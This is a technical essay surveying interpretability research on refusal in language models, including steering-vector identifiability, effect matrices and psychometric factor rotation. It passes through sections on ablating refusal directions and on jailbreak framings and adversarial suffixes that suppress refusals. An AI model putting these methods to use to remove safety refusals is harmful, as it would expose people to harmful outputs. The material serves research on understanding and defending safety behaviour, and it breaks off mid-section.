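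Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument. For small changes, steering along v changes the model's output by about Jv, where J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each coordinate. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, so we can't tell from behaviour which one the model uses. In the example, steering along (1, −1) doesn't change the readout, so steering by (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) raises it by the same amount, 1.41. A single number such as the refusal readout has only one gradient, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions, small steps along the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to that gradient barely change it. There may not be any direction that leaves a model's whole output unchanged, because that output consists of a score for every possible token.

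Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They steered two models towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, using either a difference in means or a principal component. The two vectors had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their effects on each trait differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the effects would also be similar if neither vector did much, which is plausible for the pair with a cosine of −0.54.

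### Representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues recognise that two directions being perpendicular isn't enough to show that they are separate mechanisms. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. This can happen because later layers compute new values from whatever the ablation leaves. If a layer copies x₁ onto the second axis, ablating the first axis before that layer removes both x₁ and its copy.

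They therefore propose a stricter standard. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer in a chosen set,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ ablated, λ),

and the same holds with λ and μ swapped. In words, ablating either direction doesn't change how strongly the activation points along the other. To find such directions, Wollschläger and colleagues added a penalty to their search for any change in these cosines over the first 90% of layers. Each new direction had to be independent of the difference in means and of all the directions already found.

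They found several directions that each suppressed refusal significantly more often than random vectors did, although the suppression rate declined as they searched for more. They suggest that the growing list of constraints made the search harder, or that the model has only a limited number of such directions. When they ablated the directions together in Gemma 2 2B, the suppression rate rose with each one added. With four or more directions, it exceeded the rate for the difference in means, but it rose little after the fourth. Ablating differences in means from several layers together brought no improvement. They take this as evidence that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

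They also tested whether prompts can affect these directions, since a direction that no text can affect would tell us little about normal behaviour. They ran an automated search for text that, when added to harmful prompts, makes the model answer and also weakens the first independent direction. The text did weaken the direction, and the model answered 36% of the prompts, about as many as when they ablated the direction. But the search also optimised directly for answers, so we can't attribute the 36% to the weakened direction.

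### How one readout can nearly pass the test

Suppose we add a third coordinate to the example, with a value of 20 that does not affect the readout. The harmful activation is now (3, 3, 20), and its cosine with the second axis is 3/√418 ≈ 0.147. Ablating the first axis leaves (0, 3, 20) and changes the cosine to 3/√409 ≈ 0.148. By symmetry, ablating the second axis changes the cosine with the first by the same amount. The two axes are very nearly representationally independent, although both affect the same readout. The penalty would be only about 0.001 here, even with the weight of 200 that Wollschläger and colleagues give it.

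Without the third coordinate, the cosine would rise from 0.71 to 1 and the pair would clearly fail, so the result depends on a component unrelated to refusal. Real activations probably have large components of this kind, such as the shared offset and the topic of the prompt.

Testing many layers can reveal that one direction feeds another. If a later layer had copied the second component from the first, ablating the first axis would have reduced the cosine from 0.147 to zero. But two directions can also feed the same later computation without affecting each other. The test would detect this only if that computation wrote its result along one of the two directions. If it wrote the decision to refuse along a third direction, both cosines could stay the same while the decision changed.

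One readout can explain why ablating more directions together steadily improves the result, because ablating k of N equal axes removes k/N of the readout. One readout doesn't as easily explain why four directions together did better than the difference in means. The penalty makes the four nearly perpendicular to the difference in means, since ablating one of two overlapping directions would also remove part of the other. If harmful prompts shift activations along the readout direction, perpendicular directions can't together remove more than 100% of the readout. The four would have to remove more of it than the difference in means does, so the difference in means must account for less than half, and a search for the best single direction should find a much better one. But on Gemma 2 2B, the trained direction had a suppression rate of 79.9%, against 78.6% for the difference in means.

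This is the paper's best evidence for more than one mechanism. It is not conclusive, because the target texts used in the search may have kept the trained direction close to the difference in means, and the joint ablation covers only one model.

Several directions could also arise without separate mechanisms. Labunets suggests that they come from varied opening words in the training refusals. If so, some directions might differ in which opening words they make more likely, rather than in why the model refuses.

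### Tracing where the directions lead

Tracing which parts of the model carry each direction's effect tests for convergence more directly. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) did this in *What Drives Representation Steering?* for three refusal vectors in each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. One vector was the difference in means, and they trained the other two on example responses.

They ran each model with and without steering, then let only some of the connections between its components carry the steered values, keeping the rest at their unsteered values. For the difference-in-means direction, about 10% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect on the model's next-token scores. They call such a set a circuit.

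The three vectors had pairwise cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. Each vector also kept most of its effect when restricted to a circuit found for another vector. Random circuits twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

This is good evidence that quite different directions can work through the same mechanism. However, the three vectors are not perpendicular. Their cosines are larger than the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so they share a component, which may be why they work through the same circuit. Cheng and colleagues also steered at only one layer in each model. Repeating the experiment with the representationally independent directions in Gemma 2 2B would be a strong test of whether those directions work through different mechanisms.

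### The effect matrix

Another approach is to measure several outcomes for each direction. The results form an effect matrix E, where Eᵢⱼ is the change in outcome j when we intervene on direction i. The outcomes could include how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and whether it describes a request as harmful when asked.

If all the outcomes depend on a single internal quantity, and the effects are proportional to the change in it, then

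Eᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼ,

where aᵢ is how much direction i changes the quantity and bⱼ is how strongly outcome j responds. Every row is then a multiple of the same list of numbers, and the matrix has rank one. For example, the rows (40, 20) and (20, 10) have rank one, and the second direction looks like a weaker version of the first. The rows (40, 20) and (10, 30) have rank two, which is evidence that the directions affect separate components.

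If we measure only one outcome, the matrix has one column and its rank can't exceed one, however many directions we test. So finding more directions that suppress refusal can't by itself establish separate components. A single outcome can reveal a bent boundary like the one described earlier, but only if we vary several coordinates in combination. Measuring more outcomes doesn't always raise the rank, either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* measured both refusal and over-refusal, and found that steering along directions for different categories gave the same trade-off between the two.

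Research on sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, shows which comparisons can distinguish one component from two. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that steering along a direction for sycophantic agreement changed sycophancy but barely affected genuine agreement. In longer conversations, this direction had 13 times as much effect on sycophancy as a direction for genuine agreement had, and neither affected praise. The 13-fold difference alone is compatible with a single component (rank one), because the second direction may be weak. To show two components, the second direction must also have a clear effect on something that the first affects less.

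### Noise and the choice of outcomes

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, provide a small effect matrix for refusal in Gemma 2 9B. They compared harmful requests with self-reference requests, which ask about the model's own hidden instructions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation using a few features, called latents, from a large learned list. For each kind of request, they ablated the 250 latents most associated with it. The model originally refused every request of both kinds, and the table shows how far its refusal rates fell, in percentage points.

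| Latents ablated | Harmful requests | Self-reference requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 45 | 0 |
| Self-reference | 5 | 65 |

Measurement error gives almost any matrix full rank, so we have to check whether the departure from rank one is larger than chance would produce. With 10 to 20 prompts per cell, the two large effects have standard errors of about 11 to 16 points. Rank one would require at least one of those effects to be close to zero, which is very unlikely.

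For larger matrices, statisticians have formal tests of rank. *Bootstrap Testing of the Rank of a Matrix* (2013) describes the usual procedure, which is to test whether the rank is zero, then one, then two, and stop at the first value the test doesn't reject. Skipping the early steps is risky because, according to *Improved Inference on the Rank of a Matrix* (2018), standard tests can reject too often when the true rank is lower than the one tested.

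The apparent rank also depends on how we measure the outcomes. Khindkar and Povarova had a language model rate how far each response complied, from 0 to 5. Ablating the harm latents raised the rating by 0.85 for harmful requests and 0.05 for self-reference requests. Ablating the self-reference latents raised it by 0.05 and 0.20 (95% confidence interval for the latter: −0.15 to 0.55). These increases were small because ablating the self-reference latents mostly replaced outright refusals with evasive replies. The matrix's second row could therefore be close to zero, so these ratings don't establish rank two.

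Even a clear rank of two doesn't show where in the model the separation lies. The one-readout example can produce the pattern in the table if harmful requests give the activation (5, 1) and self-reference requests give (1, 5). Both have a readout of 4.24. Ablating the first axis reduces the readout to 0.71 for harmful requests, which the model then answers, but only to 3.54 for self-reference requests, which it still refuses. Ablating the second axis does the reverse. The two separate components here detect different kinds of request and feed a single decision. To find separate components after detection, we need to measure different outcomes on the same prompts.

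Khindkar and Povarova consider this possibility but favour two separate circuits, because the two sets of latents have their effects at different layers. This is weak evidence, since two detectors could also form at different depths before feeding one decision. At layer 31 of 42, ablating the harm latents also increased compliance with self-reference requests, by 0.65, which fits a shared late stage at least as well as separate circuits. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* reports perpendicular directions for two categories of harm, but likewise acknowledges that it can't yet prove the two are causally distinct.

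### Ceilings and non-linear readouts

One readout can produce a matrix of rank two even on a single prompt. Suppose the model refuses when the readout is above 3 and includes a warning when it is above 1. The readout starts at 4.24. Ablating the first axis lowers it to 2.12, which stops the refusal but not the warning. Ablating the diagonal lowers it to zero, which stops both. If we record 1 for an outcome that changed and 0 for one that didn't, the two ablations give the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the matrix has rank two. Refusal rates can cause the same problem, because they can't go below 0% or above 100%.

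Psychologists handle this with state-trace analysis, which doesn't assume that effects are proportional. Titz (2025) explains in *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* that if one hidden variable drives two outcomes, and neither outcome ever falls as the variable rises, then one outcome can't rise while the other falls. If we plot one outcome against the other, the points must lie on a curve that never turns down. The rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) satisfy this condition. The rows (40, 20) and (10, 30) do not, because the first direction has the larger effect on one outcome and the smaller effect on the other. Such a reversal is much stronger evidence for two components than rank alone.

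An earlier study found that people with psychopathy were worse than healthy people at judging others' feelings but not at judging their beliefs, which suggested two separate abilities. When Jarvis, Keage and colleagues reanalysed the group averages in *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* (2023), they found no significant departure from a single rising curve. But a single curve did not fit their own data from 114 older adults, so the method can also support more than one dimension.

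Language models suit this method because researchers can steer the same prompt at many strengths. If a single quantity controls both refusal and warnings, plotting one against the other should give the same curve for every direction, even if some directions need more steering to move along it. Researchers have to compare directions on one prompt at a time, because averaging over prompts like (5, 1) and (1, 5) could produce different curves from a single readout. They also have to stop before the steering makes the text incoherent, since incoherence would affect both outcomes for another reason.

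## Why does a subspace not come with its own axes?

Suppose experiments have shown that refusal depends on two components, which span a plane in activation space. The components might be how harmful the request is and how firmly the model declines. To name them, a researcher has to choose two axes in the plane, but the factor model doesn't determine their directions.

### One subspace, many sets of axes

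The factor model writes a list of scores as x = Λf + e. Let T be any invertible matrix with one row and one column for each factor. Then

Λf = Λ(TT⁻¹)f = (ΛT)(T⁻¹f).

The loadings ΛT with the factors T⁻¹f therefore produce the same scores as the loadings Λ with the factors f. Psychometricians call this rotational indeterminacy. If they require the new factors to be uncorrelated with variance one, T has to be a rotation or a reflection, but it can be at any angle. If they allow correlated factors, the new axes need not be perpendicular.

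The columns of ΛT span the same subspace as the columns of Λ, because each column of ΛT is a combination of the columns of Λ and, since T is invertible, the reverse is also true. The fit to the data and the share of each item's variance that the factors explain also stay the same.

The same holds for ablating a whole subspace of activations. If the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors and Q is a rotation, then (RQ)(RQ)ᵀ = RQQᵀRᵀ = RRᵀ, so the result doesn't depend on the basis. The result of ablating a single axis does, so a claim that the second axis of a refusal subspace controls tone depends on which basis was chosen.

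More data won't determine the axes if the factors follow a normal distribution. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that means and covariances completely determine a normal distribution, and that there are too few covariances to determine the axes. With four observed variables and four factors, for example, there are 10 distinct variances and covariances but 16 loadings to find.

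PCA returns definite axes because it orders directions by variance. *σ-PCA* (2023) compares this to finding the axes of an ellipse, which are fixed except for which end is positive. However, the longest axis need not correspond to any one cause. If the variances are equal, the ellipse becomes a circle and PCA no longer determines a unique set of axes.

### Four items, three descriptions

Suppose two vocabulary items load 0.8 and 0.7 on a verbal factor, two arithmetic items load 0.8 and 0.7 on a numerical factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.5. The items within each pair then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Items from different pairs correlate at half the product of their loadings, which gives 0.32, 0.28 or 0.245.

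The table shows two other sets of loadings that imply exactly the same correlations. The factors in both of these are uncorrelated.

| Item | Verbal, numerical | General, contrast | General, verbal-specific, numerical-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary 1 | 0.80, 0 | 0.69, 0.40 | 0.57, 0.57, 0 |
| Vocabulary 2 | 0.70, 0 | 0.61, 0.35 | 0.49, 0.49, 0 |
| Arithmetic 1 | 0, 0.80 | 0.69, −0.40 | 0.57, 0, 0.57 |
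| Arithmetic 2 | 0, 0.70 | 0.61, −0.35 | 0.49, 0, 0.49 |

The middle description has one factor that raises all four scores and another that raises the vocabulary scores and lowers the arithmetic scores. The correlation between the two vocabulary items is 0.69 × 0.61 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.56. The correlation between the first vocabulary item and the first arithmetic item is 0.69² − 0.40² = 0.32.

The last description splits each original factor into a part that both share and a part of its own. We multiply every loading by √0.5 ≈ 0.71 and enter the result twice, once under the general factor and once under the specific one. Each of these factors contributes 0.28 to the correlation between the vocabulary items, which again totals 0.56. Items from different pairs share only the general factor, so their correlations are products such as 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.32.

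This last description has three factors, but the loadings still span only two dimensions because the first column is the sum of the other two. It isn't strictly a rotation, since it adds an unobserved variable, but we can't rule it out from the correlations. So a researcher can name more factors than the subspace has dimensions.

### How rotation methods choose

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist who developed factor analysis with several factors, proposed choosing the axes that give simple structure, meaning a table of loadings with many zeros. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) quotes the five rules from his 1947 book. Each item should have a zero loading on at least one factor, and each factor should have zero loadings for several items. For any two factors, several items should load on only one, few should load on both, and, with four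 or more factors, many should load on neither.

Thurstone rotated the axes by hand and judged the result by plotting one factor's loadings against another's. He wanted to see two streaks of points running out from the origin, one along each axis. If the points filled a circle evenly, he wrote, the figure "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

Varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958, replaced this judgement with a formula. With p items and loadings λ, it selects the rotation that maximises

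V = Σ over factors [ average of λ⁴ − (average of λ²)² ],

where the averages run over the items. The expression in brackets is the variance of the squared loadings, which is large when a factor has some big loadings and some close to zero. For the general factor and contrast in the table, V is about 0.004. Turning both axes by 45 degrees raises it to 0.125, the maximum for this example. Each vocabulary item then loads 0.77 or 0.68 on the first factor and about 0.2 on the second, and the arithmetic items do the reverse.

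No rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated can remove those loadings of 0.2. Varimax assumes that the underlying causes are unrelated and that each item depends mainly on one of them. It is also a poor way to look for a general factor. If every item loads equally on a factor, that factor's squared loadings have zero variance and add nothing to V.

Oblique rotation allows the factors to correlate. In the example, it can place the axes 60 degrees apart, since cos 60° = 0.5, and recover the zeros exactly. One way to find such axes is to minimise the sum of the absolute loadings, which is 4.1 for the general factor and contrast, 3.7 for the varimax solution and 3.0 for the original correlated factors.

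*Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems* (Liu, Wallin and colleagues, 2022) proves that this criterion recovers the true loadings, apart from the order and sign of the factors, if each item loads on at most one factor. It can fail when some items load on two. In the paper's example, three of the seven items load on both factors, and the true loadings minimize the sum of the square roots of the absolute loadings but not the sum of the absolute loadings themselves. Oblique methods of this kind therefore still assume that most of the true loadings are zero.

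Oblique axes also make the amount of a factor in an activation ambiguous. Take two unit directions 60 degrees apart, u = (1, 0) and v = (0.5, 0.87), and an activation of (1, 0). Its component along v is 0.5, but if we write it as a combination of u and v, it is one unit of u and none of v. Refusal directions often have cosines near 0.5 with each other, so an activation can have a sizeable component along one direction only because it contains the other.

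If researchers have a theory, they can use target rotation, which brings the loadings as close as possible to a table specified in advance. This assumes the theory is roughly right. Tuazon, Abubo and Olea (2026), in *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models*, point out that researchers often don't know enough to specify numerical targets, and that the result can depend on the values they choose. Their method instead uses similarities between items, for example in wording, and looks for axes on which similar items have similar loadings. In their simulations, this recovered the true structure better than classical orthogonal rotations, provided the similarities were a good guide to the loadings.

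Matching a target well is weak evidence for the theory behind the target. In the four-item example, a target with a general factor and a contrast would produce the middle column of the table, and a target with two clusters would produce something close to the varimax solution. Both solutions would match their targets well, and both fit the correlations perfectly.

Tuazon and colleagues note that a factor with only a few large loadings is still hard to interpret if those items are unrelated to one another. The problem is more basic with activations, because their coordinates, unlike such items, have no wording, and there is little reason to expect a meaningful direction to involve only a few coordinates. Sparse autoencoders instead assume that each prompt involves only a few of the meaningful directions, which is more plausible.

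Rotation affects the names of axes even when the items being analysed are easy to read. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, factor-analysed the scores of 60 language models on 44 benchmarks and kept eight factors. Two language models helped to name each factor from the benchmarks with the highest loadings, with labels such as "Social & ethical judgment". The two models' labels were consistent, which is a useful check on the naming, but it doesn't test the choice of axes. A different rotation would put different benchmarks at the top of each factor's list.

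### Spearman, Thurstone and general intelligence

Psychologists have argued about the same choice of axes for general intelligence. In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that one general factor, which he called g, contributes to every mental test score, and that the rest of each score is specific to that test. His evidence was that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

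His theory led to a test that researchers could carry out by hand. If one factor explains the correlations among four items, then

r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃,

because each product equals the product of all four loadings. In the example above, the first product is 0.56² ≈ 0.31, while the other two are both 0.078. One factor is therefore not enough.

Thurstone (1934), in *The Vectors of Mind*, argued that such failures meant only that the correlations required more than one common factor, one of which might still be intelligence. He thought both sides had misread them, supporters of g by blaming the tests for measuring more than one thing, and opponents by concluding that g did not exist.

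Thurstone's deeper objection was about the axes. Researchers could assemble several sets of tests that each met Spearman's criterion for a single factor. When they combined tests from different sets, one factor was no longer enough, and they had to decide which of the earlier factors was g. Spearman chose perceptual tests as the reference. Thurstone replied that this choice was "statistically arbitrary", since verbal or arithmetical ability would serve equally well. He compared it to choosing whether to describe a particle's acceleration with one force or with three forces along the x, y and z axes, which is a matter of convenience.

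Thurstone proposed simple structure to make the choice less arbitrary, but it favors one of the two theories. His first rule requires every test to have at least one zero loading, and his second requires every factor to have several. A factor that contributes to every test breaks the second rule, so an analyst who follows the rules won't find g among the first set of factors.

But Thurstone's own factors correlated with one another, which brought back the general factor. In *Second-Order Factors*, Thurstone (1944) proposed analysing the correlations between factors in the same way as the correlations between tests. If one further factor explains the correlations between factors, it is a second-order general factor. He also showed how to rewrite any r factors whose correlations are explained in this way as one general factor and r specific ones. These r + 1 factors describe correlations of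 rank r, just as three factors describe a plane in the four-item example. He suggested that second-order factors might help reconcile the competing theories of intelligence.

He tested the method on 32 trapezoids whose shapes depended on four lengths. He took 16 measurements of each figure, such as areas and ratios, and analysed them as if they were test scores. The analysis recovered the four lengths as correlated factors, with a second-order factor that he interpreted as size. One of the lengths correlated with this second-order factor at 0.71. The verbal and numerical factors each have the same correlation with the general factor in the last column of the table.

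The size factor appeared because Thurstone had chosen figures whose dimensions tended to be large or small together. If he had picked the four lengths at random, he would have expected no correlations between them and no size factor. He warned that the correlations between mental abilities could also come from how researchers select their subjects. Similarly, if every violent prompt in a data set is also rude, the factors for violence and rudeness will correlate, whether or not the two are connected in the model.

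Thurstone used four lengths because a single factor can nearly always explain the correlations among three variables, so finding one would have shown little. With only two factors, as in the four-item example, even the split between general and specific is arbitrary. The two factors correlate at 0.5, so their correlations with the general factor only have to multiply to 0.5. They could both be 0.71, or they could be 0.8 and 0.625.

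Second-order factors removed much of the mathematical disagreement, and models with a general factor, g, above several narrower abilities are now standard in intelligence research. Better data can settle some of the remaining disagreement. If g acts on tests only through the narrower abilities, the ratio of general to specific loadings must be the same for every test in a group. Three or more tests per group are enough to check this. The ratio can vary when g acts on each test directly, so some patterns of correlation can distinguish the two theories.

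The correlations do not establish whether g is a single cause. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, describes the long dispute between Spearman and Godfrey Thomson, who thought that g might be a mathematical artefact. In Thomson's model, the mind has a very large number of small independent elements, or bonds, and each test draws on a random sample of them. If one test uses 64% of the bonds and another uses 49%, they will share about 0.64 × 0.49 ≈ 31% of them by chance. The expected correlation is

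0.64 × 0.49 / √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56,

which is exactly what one general factor with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 implies. With more tests, the correlations still fit one factor, although no single thing in the mind corresponds to it. Spearman thought that Thomson's arguments were contrived. Deciding between the two accounts requires evidence about how the mind works, since the correlations are the same in both.

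Two refusal directions with a cosine of 0.5 could likewise be two related mechanisms or a shared refusal core with additions for each category. Language model researchers have an advantage here because they can intervene on the proposed components.

### When the shape of the data fixes the axes

The data leave the rotation of the axes completely undetermined only when at least two of the factors are normally distributed. If two independent normal factors have the same variance, a plot of one against the other is a round cloud that looks the same however it is rotated. Rohe and Zeng rely on Maxwell's theorem, which shows that no other independent variables have this symmetry. Any other distribution gives the cloud corners or spikes that can reveal the axes.

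Suppose each of two independent factors is zero in 90% of cases and otherwise 3.16 or −3.16 with equal probability. Both have variance one and they are uncorrelated, so their covariances are the same as those of two independent normal factors with variance one. But most of the non-zero points lie on one axis or the other, forming a four-pointed star. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, these points fall between them, and the new axes are clearly wrong.

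Kurtosis measures this as the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal variable has a kurtosis of 3, and heavy tails, meaning many values far from the mean, make it larger. In the example, the kurtosis is 10 along each true axis and (10 + 6 + 10)/4 = 6.5 along the diagonals, so choosing the directions with the highest kurtosis recovers the factors.

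Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the general form of this idea. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a normal distribution than the variables themselves, so the original components should be the least normal combinations of the data. Analysts often use PCA to find a subspace first, then use ICA to choose a rotation within it. According to *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), ICA cannot recover all the original components if even two of them are normally distributed. A single normal component is not a problem, because only one direction remains once ICA has found the others. Even when ICA recovers the components, it does not determine their order, sign or scale.

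Rohe and Zeng show that varimax does something similar when applied to respondents' scores on the principal components. These scores have fixed variance, so maximising V maximises their average fourth power, and hence their kurtosis. Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax recovers the true factors in large data sets if the factors are independent and heavy-tailed and some technical conditions hold. They also prove that a factor has heavy tails if it is zero in more than five sixths of cases, so a plot with Thurstone's streaks is evidence that the axes can be recovered.

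They illustrate this with 300,000 articles from the *New York Times*, recording which of 102,660 words each one contains. From the first 50 principal components, they removed 12 that depended on a few unusual articles, then kept the first eight of the rest because the scree plot had a gap after the eighth. Plots of these components against each other show streaks at an angle to the axes, and varimax rotates the axes to line up with the streaks. This suggests that the choice of axes reflects something in the articles, though it doesn't determine what the axes should be called.

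The result for prompts would depend on how many of each kind the researcher includes. Suppose half the prompts are harmful and half are in French, independently of each other, and each property shifts the activations along its own direction. Plotted along these two directions, the prompts fall at the four corners of a square. The kurtosis is 1 along each true axis and 2 along the diagonals. Varimax would choose the diagonals, and its first axis would run from harmless English prompts to harmful French ones. An ICA method that also counts light tails as non-normal would find the right axes, because a kurtosis of 1 is further than 2 from the normal distribution's 3.

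If only 10% of the prompts were harmful and 10% were in French, the kurtosis would be 8.1 along the true axes and 5.6 along the diagonals, so varimax would find the true axes. When a share q of the prompts has a property, the kurtosis is 1/(q(1 − q)) − 3, which is above 3 when q is below about 21%. Most studies of refusal use equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, which is sensible for a difference in means but the wrong design for varimax.

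Factors that are close to normal are harder to separate. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, study when varimax works and fails as the tails get lighter and the number of factors grows. This matters for small data sets. With 200 prompts, the sample kurtosis of a normal variable has a standard error of roughly √(24/200) ≈ 0.35, so a factor with a true kurtosis of 3.3 would be hard to distinguish from a normal one, which has a kurtosis of 3.

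ICA's independence requirement is a more serious obstacle for refusal. A chat model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, so a prompt's harmfulness and the model's refusal are strongly related. ICA would still return two axes, but the proof that they are the right ones would no longer apply. A researcher could weaken the relation by adding many harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

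### Factor scores are a separate problem

Fixing the axes determines how each item depends on the factors, but not how much of each factor a particular person has. Edwin Wilson raised this problem when he reviewed Spearman's 1927 book on g. With ten tests and one general factor, each person's ten observed scores give ten equations, which are too few to determine the eleven unobserved values (one for the general factor and ten for the specific parts).

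Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, explains how large the resulting ambiguity can be. The best linear estimate of a factor from the observed scores has some squared correlation ρ² with the factor itself. The rest of the factor, with variance 1 − ρ², is unrelated to the scores. We can therefore add any variable with this variance to the estimate, as long as it is unrelated to the scores, and get a version of the factor that satisfies the model. We can also subtract it and get another version that fits equally well. The correlation between these two versions is

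ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1.

If ρ² = 0.5, two equally valid versions of the same factor can be uncorrelated, so a person who scores high on one may score low on the other.

For a single factor, ρ² = S/(1 + S), where S is the sum of λ²/(1 − λ²) over the items. Ten items with loadings of 0.3 give S = 0.99 and ρ² ≈ 0.50, so the lowest possible correlation between two versions of the factor is about 0. With 100 such items, ρ² rises to 0.91 and the lowest possible correlation to 0.82. Peeters proves that the ambiguity disappears as the number of items grows without limit, provided that each factor affects a fixed share of them and the effects don't become vanishingly small.

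Some statisticians, including David Bartholomew, have argued that this is only ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved value, which researchers can report with a margin of error. Peeters agrees that they should report it but thinks this doesn't solve the problem, because the best estimates don't have the distribution that the model assigns to the factor. Either way, a single factor score can look more definite than it is. The skill scores that Maimon and colleagues calculated for language models are estimates of this kind. Their "Precision & fidelity" factor depends on few benchmarks, so a model's score on it is probably less certain than its scores on the broader factors.

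The problem does not arise when researchers compute a coordinate directly from an activation. The coordinate depends only on numbers they have already recorded, so there is no unobserved part to fill in, and everyone who uses the same direction gets the same number. The same applies to several directions at once. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that if a model has no noise term and at least as many observed variables as components, anyone who knows the mixing matrix can invert it to get the components.

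Score indeterminacy returns if a researcher treats the coordinates as noisy measurements of something unobserved, as Shafran and colleagues do when they fit factor models to activations. The indeterminacy may be small because there are so many coordinates. If 4,096 of them each loaded 0.1 on a factor and had independent noise, any two versions of the factor would correlate at 0.95 or more. Real activations have correlated noise, so the correlation could be lower. But steering and ablation use only the computed component, so the uncertainty there is about whether the direction is right and what it represents.

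## Can anything in a language model fix the axes and justify their names?

Test scores determine a set of axes only when the factors have a suitable distribution. With a language model, researchers can also examine what training changed, study how the model turns activations into words, or intervene and observe the result. Any of these methods can single out axes in a refusal subspace if we accept some assumption about how the model works.

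### The largest changes in safety training

One assumption is that the directions worth naming are the ones along which something varies most. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, applied it to the changes that safety training makes. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on harmless requests and on harmful ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. At each layer, they recorded activations before and after training and fitted the linear map that best turns one into the other:

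x(after) ≈ Wx(before) + b.

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I and b would be zero. The matrix W − I therefore describes how the change depends on the activation. Its singular value decomposition is a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. An activation with a component of 1 along vᵢ moves by σᵢ along uᵢ. Pan and colleagues took the vᵢ as their directions, in order of σᵢ. Any shift that training adds equally to every activation goes into b and doesn't affect these directions.

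They counted dimensions with the fixed-share rule described earlier, which keeps the fewest terms that reach a chosen share of the total σ². In the model they trained with supervised examples, one term was enough in the first ten layers at every threshold they tried. The count peaked around layer 20 and fell back to one at the last layer. In a second model, trained on pairs of better and worse responses, the count kept rising to the last layer.

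The largest direction predicted refusal well in the later layers, and removing the one at layer 25 eliminated all of the supervised model's refusals. It is slightly unclear what counts as a refusal here, because the main text describes supervised training on refusals, but according to the appendix the target output was a label, safe or unsafe. If so, the direction may have more to do with classifying a prompt than with declining a request in conversation.

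To name the smaller directions, Pan and colleagues used relevance propagation, which divides the size of a component among the input tokens that contributed to it. They illustrate the names with a single handcrafted prompt that combines several jailbreak tricks. These are four of the directions at layer 14:

| Direction | Tokens with high relevance | Interpretation | Relevance to the refusal direction at layer 25 |
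|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | "divisive", "ideologies" | Harmful subject | 0.517 |
| 2nd | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | Hypothetical framing | −0.108 |
| 5th | "Chat", "G", "PT" | Role-play | 0.094 |
| 6th | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | Friendly opening requested in an imaginary scenario | 0.086 |

The sixth is the only smaller direction they tested by removing it alone. The model then stopped refusing prompts made by PAIR, a jailbreak that often has the features in the last row, but still refused other attacks. Its perplexity on ordinary text (higher means worse prediction) rose from 6.59 to 7.32, but the original model had scored 7.10, so general damage is unlikely to explain such a selective effect. The tokens are the only evidence for the names "hypothetical framing" and "role-play".

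Pan and colleagues did not try other axes, which might fit better because singular value decomposition always returns perpendicular directions, even when the underlying changes are not perpendicular. Suppose that training teaches a model to respond to role-play along a unit direction a, and to hypothetical framing along a unit direction b with a cosine of 0.5 to a. If the two responses are equally strong and move the activation in perpendicular directions, the first singular direction is halfway between a and b (σ² = 1.5), and the second is along their difference (σ² = 0.5). These are a general factor and a contrast, as in the four-item example, although training taught the model neither.

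Pan and colleagues also prove that, if training has converged, every direction in their space contributes to the training goal. This result can't determine which directions should be the axes, because the halfway direction is in the space and therefore contributes too.

The selective removal is better evidence, but it fixes the axis only roughly. Suppose the model stops refusing PAIR prompts once 70% of one component is removed, and keeps refusing prompts from another attack as long as no more than 30% of a perpendicular component is removed. Ablating an axis in the plane of the two components, at an angle θ from the first, removes a share cos²θ of the first and sin²θ of the second. Ablating any axis within 33 degrees of the first component would therefore stop the model refusing PAIR prompts while it kept refusing the other attack.

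### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for a kind of simple structure in which each activation, rather than each test, depends on few factors. The network first computes a list of latents z from the activation x, then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

z = s(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂z + b₂.

Each column of W₂ is the direction for one latent. The function s sets most latents to zero. In the TopK version, it keeps only the k largest. Training adjusts the weights to bring x̂ as close as possible to x.

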